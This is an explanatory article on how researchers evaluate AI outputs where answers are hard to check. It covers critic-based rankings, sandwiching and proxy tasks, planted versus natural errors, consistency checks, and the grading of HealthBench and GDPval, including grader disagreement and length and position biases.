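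The resulting ranking was similar to the models' rankings on three mathematics competitions with answer keys (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). Strengths estimated from four fifths of the questions also predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. These are good results, but the models' wide range of ability made the test fairly easy, since almost any sensible mathematics test would rank GPT-3.5 below GPT-5.2. The four strongest models formed a cluster at the top, and a new benchmark most needs to distinguish between models like these.

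The rankings hardly changed when a model made the final rulings instead of people, even when that model was GPT-3.5. This suggests that ruling on a narrow claim is much easier than answering the question. This result doesn't show whether the critics found the errors.

An error that no critic notices counts as a win for the model that made it. The question's author is the only critic of an answer at that stage, so a weak author may let many errors through. The formula can't separate missed errors from easy questions, because either can let an answer survive. Marro and colleagues considered giving critics a separate strength but dropped the idea for this reason.

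They estimated how many errors went undetected by looking for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that contradict each other, since at least one answer in each such pair must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4%. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. This method misses mistakes that both models make, which may be more common among the strongest models. As models improve, new critics can re-examine old answers, so a model's score can fall long after it was tested.

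## Proxy tasks: testing a checking method where the answer is known

In the debate experiments, researchers had to know the answers already to measure how often judges were right. A good checking method would help most on unsolved problems, but nobody has the answers to those. Researchers therefore test the method on a proxy task, which has a known answer that they hide from the judge. They count the wrong answers the judge accepts and the right ones the judge rejects, and hope that the error rates will be similar on questions without an answer key.

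The judge must also be unable to work out the answer alone. A mathematics professor grading school algebra would do well with any checking method or none, so the test would not show whether the method helps.

### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to set up such a test. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less skilled group tries to match the experts' judgments with help from the model but none from the experts. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the two groups'.

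In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a model to write short programs, and people who can't program then try to train it just as well. In another, people who know only English or only French try to train a model to translate as well as bilingual trainers can. The non-experts might ask the model to explain technical terms, or divide the problem among many people. They are in the position that experts will be in when a model knows more than they do, except that in the experiment someone can still tell them whether they succeeded.

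In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an Anthropic model that often made mistakes. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, the reading test from the debate experiments, with a five-minute limit for a story of about 5,000 words. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it, but the published results cover only four of the five.

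| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants worked out ways to catch the model's errors. On exam questions, they started a new conversation for each answer choice and asked whether that choice was true, so that the model might contradict itself. On the stories, they asked for a quote and searched the text for it.

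People and model together did better than either alone, but the participants didn't know when to trust the result. Even when the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the reading questions. The participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. They would have had to guess which tactics worked on questions without an answer key.

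Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each task who had outscored the model without help (84% and 89%). Including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Excluding them makes sense for sandwiching, which needs people who do worse than the model, but it makes the model's help look more beneficial than it would be for a typical group.

### GPQA: a proxy task that models outgrew

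In 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues released GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry built partly for experiments of this kind. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes their hope that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors can't fully judge themselves.

The questions suited this purpose because web access gave little help to people outside the field. According to LabIndex, a site that catalogs benchmarks, experts with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognized afterward. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scored 50% would have fallen between the two groups.

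Models have since outscored the experts. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45% on Diamond's 198 questions as of 1 September, though Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark. LabIndex reports expert accuracy of 81.3% on this subset. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65%, which LabIndex reports for GPQA as a whole. Using the lower figure makes the best model's lead over the experts look about twice as large.

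Researchers can still run experiments on GPQA by having people supervise an older, weaker model, or by telling a strong model to argue for a wrong answer. But a recent model would make a poor judge, because it can probably already answer most of the questions, and they have been public long enough to be in its training data.

The answer key is also becoming a problem. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid. The top model agreed with the key on 189 questions, so if that estimate is right, it gave the expected answer to at least seven invalid ones. It may have guessed what the question's author had in mind, or it may have learned the key. Either way, when a checker this strong disagrees with the key, the key may be wrong.

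### Planted errors

A multiple-choice key shows whether the final answer is right but not where the reasoning failed. Inserting a mistake deliberately is one way to know what the mistake is and where it occurs.

OpenAI researchers did this with computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers ran an AI critic on the altered code and had to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three tries. The researchers then trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of such code. Raters who knew about the planted bug judged whether each critique identified it. They agreed with each other more often than raters who had no known bug to look for.

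CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than programmers from the same pool, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented more bugs than they did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false claims.

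The team also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read its comments lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without the critic, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests that the critic found real errors, but the comparison favors it because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its comments may have persuaded some raters to mark down a good answer.

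### How natural errors differ from planted ones

Planted errors can differ from the ones models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues found that the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than natural bugs that human raters had caught in ChatGPT's code. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural bugs. One version of CriticGPT had learned to ignore many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

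The natural bugs weren't a fair sample either. People had already found all of them, so the set included none of the bugs that people overlook, which are the ones where a checking method would be most useful.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) contains both kinds of error, with expert notes on each. It includes one correct and one flawed solution for each of 191 GPQA Diamond questions. GPT-4 drafted the solutions, and specialists revised most of the flawed ones, trying to make the error subtle enough to fool a non-expert with web access.

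To collect natural errors, the team had GPT-4 answer medical exam questions, choosing a set on which it was usually wrong. Two clinicians reviewed each answer, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The team discarded questions on which neither clinician agreed with the official answer, which left 160 wrong answers and 62 right ones.

Five models and one clinician then judged whether the solutions were right:

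| Judge | Planted: wrong accepted | Planted: right rejected | Natural: wrong accepted | Natural: right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4.2% | 44.5% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9% | 41.9% | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 34.1% | 52.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.9% | 45.8% | 76.2% | 0% |
| One clinician | – | – | 55.6% | 8.1% |

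Every model accepted far more of the natural errors than of the planted ones, and rejected fewer right answers in the set with natural errors. Some of this may come from the subject, since the planted errors are in science and the natural ones in medicine. The correct science solutions were also rewritten from the question writers' short explanations, so the models may have rejected some of them for skipping steps. But there is good reason to expect natural errors to be harder for a model to catch than errors a specialist inserts on purpose. GPT-4 gave a wrong medical answer because something in its training made that answer look right, and a model with similar training may make the same mistake.

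Suppose that 10% of the answers to a set of hard questions are right. If o3-mini checked them with the error rates it has on planted errors, about 59% of the answers it accepted would be right. With its error rates on natural errors, only 34% would be, so a researcher who had tested it only on planted errors would trust it far too much.

Models were also better at noticing that a solution was wrong than at explaining why. o3-mini flagged 95.8% of the flawed science solutions but named the same first error as the experts in 61.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 74.9% and 41.0%. Some of this gap comes from ambiguity about which error comes first. Even a model that could compare the flawed solution with the correct one agreed with the experts only 73.8% of the time.

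A model can also reject these flawed solutions without finding any error, because nearly all of them end in a wrong answer and it can solve the question itself and compare results. That doesn't work on a bad proof of a true lemma, where the conclusion is right. The closest test in *FindTheFlaws* uses 314 explanations that correctly say whether a program works but give faulty reasons. The best model, o3-mini, identified the fault that the annotators had described in 24% of them, and a human programmer did so in 26%. These low figures may partly reflect disagreement about what the fault was. Hard2Verify, which has expert verdicts on every step of model-written proofs, is a closer proxy for research mathematics.

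Experts still outperformed models on one of the tasks in 2025. It used Lojban, an invented language with a grammar so strict that a program can check whether a sentence is valid. Models wrote arguments about the grammar of Lojban sentences, and experts marked every false or misleading claim. Another expert classified 92% of the claims correctly, compared with 84% for the best model. Obscure subjects like Lojban can give researchers a new proxy when models become too good at an old one, though the new proxy probably won't stay useful for long.

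### Consistency checks

Researchers can sometimes detect errors without an answer key, because contradictory answers can't all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) states this as a general rule. If questions are related in some way P, their correct answers must be related in some way Q. When a model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong.

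Researchers tested this method on chess, where programs have long been better than people. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela Chess Zero, which is far stronger than any human player, usually gave such positions similar ratings. But in 0.6% of 200,000 cases, its ratings differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, and in one example, rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. Even a beginner can see that at least one of those two ratings must be badly wrong. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

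The same idea works for decisions that have no agreed answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. People who disagree about who should get bail can still agree that a worse record shouldn't help a suspect get it.

These checks suit forecasts, since nobody knows the answer until the event happens or fails to happen. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a bill will pass this year and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100% but come to 80%, so at least one is too low. If the model sold bets at those prices, a buyer could pay 80 cents for two tickets, one worth $1 if the bill passes and the other worth $1 if it doesn't, and make 20 cents either way. Fluri and colleagues found that the sum of GPT-4's two answers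 differed from 100% by more than 20 points in 10.9% of such pairs.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a more refined version of this guaranteed profit to score how inconsistent a model is. They also asked whether consistent models make better forecasts. They measured forecasts by the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

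where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Consistency doesn't guarantee a good score. Suppose that one in ten bills of some kind passes. Forecaster A gives each bill a 10% chance of passing and an 80% chance of failing, which is inconsistent. Forecaster B says 90% and 10%, which add up perfectly. On the question of whether a bill will pass, their expected Brier scores are:

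A: 0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

B: 0.1 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.73

B never contradicts itself and is almost always wrong. A forecaster who says 50% to everything is consistent too, and would score 0.25.

Some checks are harder to pass without good judgment. If P has a 40% chance, and Q has a 50% chance if P happens, the chance of both must be 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Someone who says 50% to everything fails this check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 25%, not 50%. Paleka and colleagues found that violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the simple check of an event and its negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models tended to be slightly worse forecasters.

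A better model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the high correlations don't mean that consistency causes accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more accurate, or more consistent on other checks. So a consistency score may be a fair way to compare models that haven't been trained for consistency, but if developers train for it, the score could rise without the forecasts becoming more accurate.

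The same logic could expose a bad grader of mathematical proofs, since a statement and its negation can't both have a valid proof. Suppose researchers ask a model to both prove and disprove each of 100 conjectures, and the grader accepts both arguments for six of them. The grader must have accepted at least six wrong proofs, and researchers can conclude this without knowing which conjectures are true. Six is only a minimum because the test misses any wrong proof whose opposite the grader rejected. Marro and colleagues used similar reasoning when they looked for contradictory answers that had both survived criticism.

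### When a result on a proxy carries over

An error rate from a proxy task is a good predictor of the error rate on the real task only if the answers contain similar mistakes and the judge is at a similar disadvantage. For example, the debate results on hidden stories and the error rates of Kong and colleagues' grader didn't carry over well to other settings.

McAleese and colleagues ran into the same problem. After their critics had done well on planted bugs, they tried an early critic on difficult programming-contest problems. They showed people two solutions, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Reading the critic's comments didn't help significantly. The problems were so hard that the team had to generate many solutions to find a correct one, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the wrong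 ones.

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, which gives unusually direct evidence about moving from a proxy to real work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the team wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation. A change to a large program can be harmless by itself but break something in another file, so the new reviewer could search the whole program and run it.

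The team also changed what they were trying to maximize. A test with planted bugs rewards a critic for finding as many as possible, but working programmers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. The team therefore weighed the value of each comment roughly like this:

value = P(right) × time saved − time to check − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another ten minutes. The comment is worth making if its chance of being right is above 15/70, or about 21%. If a correct comment would save only ten minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. So the critic that catches the most bugs on the proxy may not be the best one to use.

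In practice, programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That is encouraging because these were real changes with natural errors. But the figure isn't an accuracy rate, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one. It also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues measured how many bugs the reviewer missed by testing it on real problems that people had already confirmed. Even with little compute, it found a large share of the serious ones, though its performance dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code when they reduced its compute. They acknowledge that this test can't show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real. Every set of annotated errors has this limitation. If a checker becomes better than the annotators, its extra findings will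 look like false alarms until somebody investigates them.

The safest way to use a proxy is to make a prediction from it and test that prediction on a small sample of the real task. Suppose the error rates from a proxy imply that 80% of accepted proofs should be right, but experts check 20 accepted proofs and find only 10 are right. If the prediction were correct, a result that bad would happen only about once in 390 times, so the researchers should stop relying on the proxy. Checking 20 proofs with one referee each would take 10 to 15 working days at First Proof's pace. The experts would also have to check some rejected proofs to find out how many good ones the method rejects.

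This sample is also the hardest part to replace. If no expert can judge the answers, researchers can only try progressively harder proxy tasks and see whether the error rates stay about the same. Steady rates would be some reason to trust the method on the next, harder task, but the contest problems show that a critic can catch one kind of error well and be of little use on a harder kind.

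## HealthBench and GDPval: grading open-ended professional work

OpenAI released two benchmarks for open-ended professional work in 2025. For HealthBench, doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, and a model grader applies it. For GDPval, professionals compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which.

### HealthBench: a rubric for every conversation

HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. OpenAI created it with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Their rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, according to TechRound, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion describes either a strength, which earns the answer up to 10 points, or a fault, which loses it up to 10.

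Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a UK government version of the benchmark, illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. Suppose a model explains the treatment well but ignores her fear of needles and gets too technical:

| Criterion | Worth | Met? | Points |
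|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | No | 0 |
| Recommends asking her doctor about doses | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | No | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | Yes | −2 |

The score is

points earned / total of all positive points = 14/22, or about 64%

Only the positive criteria count in the denominator, so a bad enough answer can score below zero. The benchmark's overall score is the average across conversations, with a floor of zero.

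An answer that met all four positive criteria but made up a clinical fact would also earn 22 − 8 = 14 points, even though it might be dangerous and the other answer is only a little cold.

For each criterion, the grader, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and that criterion alone, then marks whether the answer meets it. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59.8% and the older GPT-4o scored 32.0%. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, o3 scored 31.6% and GPT-4o scored zero.

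Doctors who wrote their own replies scored 13%. When they could work from answers by OpenAI's models of April 2025, they scored 48%, about the same as the models alone (49%). OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't usually write chat-style answers, The Decoder reports. The 13% therefore probably reflects doctors' writing style more than their knowledge, since a sensible three-sentence reply could still meet only two of ten criteria.

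### How often doctors agree about an answer

To test the grader, OpenAI asked doctors to judge whether answers met specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 doctors. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and nearly every case has verdicts from exactly two doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

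GPT-4.1, the grader, agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. When OpenAI compared doctors with one another, their macro-F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

But the doctors' agreement was modest. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two doctors marking at random at that rate would agree 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of the time. The doctors actually agreed 77.5% of the time, a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

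Arora and colleagues, who created HealthBench, described disagreement between doctors as "inherent in the exercise". Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this disagreement limits how well any grader can do. When two doctors disagree, a grader can match only one of them, so even an ideal grader would agree with at most 1 − 0.225/2, or about 89%, of the verdicts. The corresponding limit on macro-F1 is roughly 0.86, well above the grader's 0.709, so these disagreements don't fully explain its errors. The realistic limit is somewhat lower, because some pairs of doctors must have agreed by chance.

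The doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness were not the main cause of the disagreement. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked important facts, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty had almost no effect, with a rate of 13.4%. Benchmark designers could therefore reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts, but this would remove only a small part of it. No doctor judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how often doctors would have disagreed with themselves.

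In the insulin example, a dispute over whether the answer addressed the fear of needles would change its score by 6/22, or 27 percentage points. Over 5,000 conversations, such disputes mostly average out if the grader agrees with different doctors at random, but not if it consistently agrees with, say, doctors who prefer cautious answers. A model could then gain several points by becoming more cautious, even though half the doctors might think its answers had become worse.

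The agreement figures also cover only 34 of the criteria, which apply to many conversations and which several doctors had already agreed were important. Doctors might agree more or less often about the tens of thousands of other criteria, which each apply to only one conversation.

A change of grader can affect the scores considerably. Inspect Evals used the cheaper GPT-4o mini as its grader:

| Model | Conversations | OpenAI's score | Rerun |
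|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | All types | 60% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All types | 52% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | All types | 16% | 22% |
| o1 | Difficult subset | 8% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Difficult subset | 2% | 21% |

High scores fell and low scores rose, as you would expect if the grader made more random mistakes, withholding points from good answers and giving them to bad ones. Most of the reruns used only 250 conversations, and the version of Gemini was newer, but neither difference seems likely to explain the rise in Claude's score from 2% to 21%. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model graded it.

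### Faults that nobody listed

A rubric can only measure what its writers thought of. Suppose the model also tells the woman with diabetes to inject again whenever she can't remember whether she has taken her insulin. A double dose could cause dangerously low blood sugar, but none of the six criteria clearly covers this advice, so the answer could still score 100%.

Doctors could add a general criterion against unsafe advice, but then the grader would have to decide what is unsafe. *ExecRubrics* (2026) criticizes criteria such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" for leaving the hardest part of the judgment to the grader. A specific criterion is easier to apply but covers fewer faults.

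The weights are another problem. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one criterion more than another and doesn't formally link its criteria to medical evidence. It proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines instead. That would make the standard easier to inspect, but guidelines don't cover everything a patient might ask or how to calm someone who is afraid of needles.

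Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that researchers should judge medical AI by what happens to patients. They point out that if researchers treat experts' opinions as correct in a benchmark, they can hardly recognize an answer that is better than the experts'. They also compared criteria from HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 criteria, contradicted 28 and did not address 67, so a model can occasionally lose points for following a guideline. Measuring patients' outcomes would avoid this, but it takes much longer and requires knowing what would have happened after different advice.

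The average score can also hide occasional bad answers, and a patient might receive one of them. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than the average, and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

OpenAI addressed some of these problems in HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026. The conversations represent work clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI selected them from 15,079 candidates and deliberately included many its own models found difficult. In about a third of the conversations, doctors tried to make the model fail. At least three doctors wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds, which makes an overlooked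 fault less likely.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, which ran on GPT-5.4, and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and web access. This comparison is fairer to doctors than the original one, but GPT-5.4 also graded the answers. The choice of questions, however, puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage compared with models that fail on different questions.

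OpenAI has continued to report scores on the original HealthBench. LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists a raw score of 55.6 and a length-adjusted score of 57.0 for a preview version of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The raw score is lower than o3's a year earlier, but the newer model may have lost some points for brevity, since its answers averaged only 1,764 characters. In September, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra because the test had been misconfigured.

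### GDPval: comparing AI work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from gross domestic product (GDP). It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital.

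Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually reference files, and the finished work by the professional. One request, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, is for a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan must show where five musicians stand, where their microphones and speakers go, and what sound each speaker carries. The average task would take a professional about seven hours. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times to check that it was realistic and that somebody else could complete it.

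The published scores come from a public subset of 220 tasks. An expert in the occupation sees the request, the reference files and the unlabeled pieces of work, then ranks the pieces and explains the ranking. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the task writers also wrote scoring rubrics for their occupations to make the judgments more consistent, but the main result is still the expert's preference.

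Expert grading is expensive. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so judging one model takes about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year.

When *GDPval* launched, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, Fortune (2025) reported. A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* gives roughly 74% for the top model.

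These figures count a tie as a success for the model. Epoch AI uses the share of outright wins for its main chart and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. If a model wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 50, its win rate is 30%, but its wins plus ties come to 50%. The professional won 20 more comparisons than the model, yet the 50% could be mistaken for equality. With 20% ties, a model that won and lost equally often would score 60%. The top model, at 74%, won more often than it lost unless almost half the comparisons were ties.

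### What experts' disagreement does to the win rate

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement by giving each verdict a value: 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts on the same work,

agreement = 1 − |first value − second value|

so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Two experts agreed 71% of the time on average. The team's automated grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time. The gap of five points sounds small, but a grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%. Measured from that level, the automated grader lost about a quarter of the agreement that experts had with each other.

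Disagreement also pulls win rates toward the middle. Suppose that one piece of work is truly better in every comparison, that each expert picks it with probability c, and that nobody declares a tie. Two experts then agree with probability

c² + (1 − c)²

This is 71% if c is about 82%. A model that did better work than the professional on every task would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. This is a rough estimate, and the limit would be higher for a model with a large lead, because experts agree more often when the difference is obvious. Still, a score of 74% could represent a larger advantage than it seems to.

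Experts may disagree because they want different things, but the calculation assumes that one of them made a mistake. Suppose half of them care most about accurate figures and the other half about a clear layout. A model whose layout is always better than the professional's and whose figures are always worse would win 50% of its comparisons, and so would a model whose work was about as good as the professional's in both respects. More experts would make both scores more precise, but a reader could tell the two models apart only from the experts' written reasons.

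At launch, those reasons showed that Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest in layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that over 80% of the tasks called for formatted files such as PDFs and spreadsheets, and that Claude lagged far behind professionals on plain text. Appearance is part of the job in a slide presentation, so rewarding it isn't necessarily unfair. But an expert may also trust wrong figures more when they are in a tidy table.

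Some formatting faults were easy to fix. Stray black squares had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, and had it select the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by about five points.

### A preference without a standard

A comparison shows which piece of work an expert prefers, but not whether either is good enough to use. If both contain the same serious error, one can still win.

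To find out how bad GPT-5's losing work was, Patwardhan and colleagues showed some of it to other experts. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. The win rate counts all of these equally as losses, even though an employer could use a slightly worse slide deck but would have to throw away a dangerous care plan.

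The win rate is also a poor guide to how much time AI would save. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average. But somebody has to check the result, which took experts an average of 109 minutes, and then redo the work if it isn't good enough. With a win rate of 39%, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as before. The calculation probably underestimates the speedup from GPT-5, because some losing work was acceptable or needed only small changes. However, it ignores the harm from a serious mistake that the checker misses.

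Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval to correlate with practical usefulness. But they point out that its tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. For example, a lawyer may have to talk to a client for an hour to find out which document the client needs.

Patwardhan and colleagues largely agree. To test this problem, they cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. OpenAI says future versions will include more interaction and more ambiguous tasks. That would make the test more realistic but may make comparisons harder, because a professional and a model who ask the client different questions may then do different tasks.

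Artificial Analysis has since used the public tasks to compare models against each other in a benchmark called GDPval-AA. The benchmark reports Elo ratings, a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry strengths from the section on debate. In version 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so these three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons.

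This version can still distinguish between models after they have all surpassed the professionals. But the ratings have no human reference point, so they don't show how often Claude would beat a lawyer or a nurse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed rating of 1600, and Claude's rating implies that it would beat that model about 82% of the time.

### Length, position and a grader's own style

The experts disagree about the work itself, but a model grader can also respond to features that have little to do with quality.

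Long answers have an advantage under a rubric because each extra sentence may meet another positive criterion, and it lowers the score only if it triggers a penalty. HealthBench Professional therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). A 4,000-character answer loses about 5.9 points. This discourages padding, but it also penalizes an answer that needs the space, such as a summary of a complicated medical history.

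Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *LFQA-E*, tested how well automated graders compare long answers. Their dataset has 1,618 questions in English and Chinese and 7,323 pairs of answers of similar quality. People with relevant training compared each pair with a reference answer and either chose the more accurate and complete one or declared a tie. The table shows how often various judges reached the same verdict:

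| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% |
| Length alone | 42.8% | 52.6% |

On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o did barely better than a rule that considered only length. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was judging by length, since the two could have made different mistakes. But when Fan and colleagues read several graders' explanations, they found that the graders often missed the key points or didn't mark an answer down for irrelevant or incorrect material. A grader with those weaknesses is likely to overrate a long, rambling answer. Newer models may not be much better. GPT-5 averaged 62.5% across the two languages, compared with 79.9% for people.

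The graders also missed most ties. When people had judged two answers equal, the best grader agreed only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. This would distort a score like GDPval's. If experts would call 20% of comparisons ties, and a model grader split these evenly between wins and losses, the win rate would rise by ten percentage points and the rate of wins plus ties would fall by ten.

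A grader may also favor an answer for its position, such as coming first. If a grader picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the human work always comes first, the AI will win only 40% of comparisons that should be even. Randomizing the order removes this bias from the average win rate. Running each comparison in both orders also identifies the pairs on which the grader changes its choice, and researchers can count those as ties.

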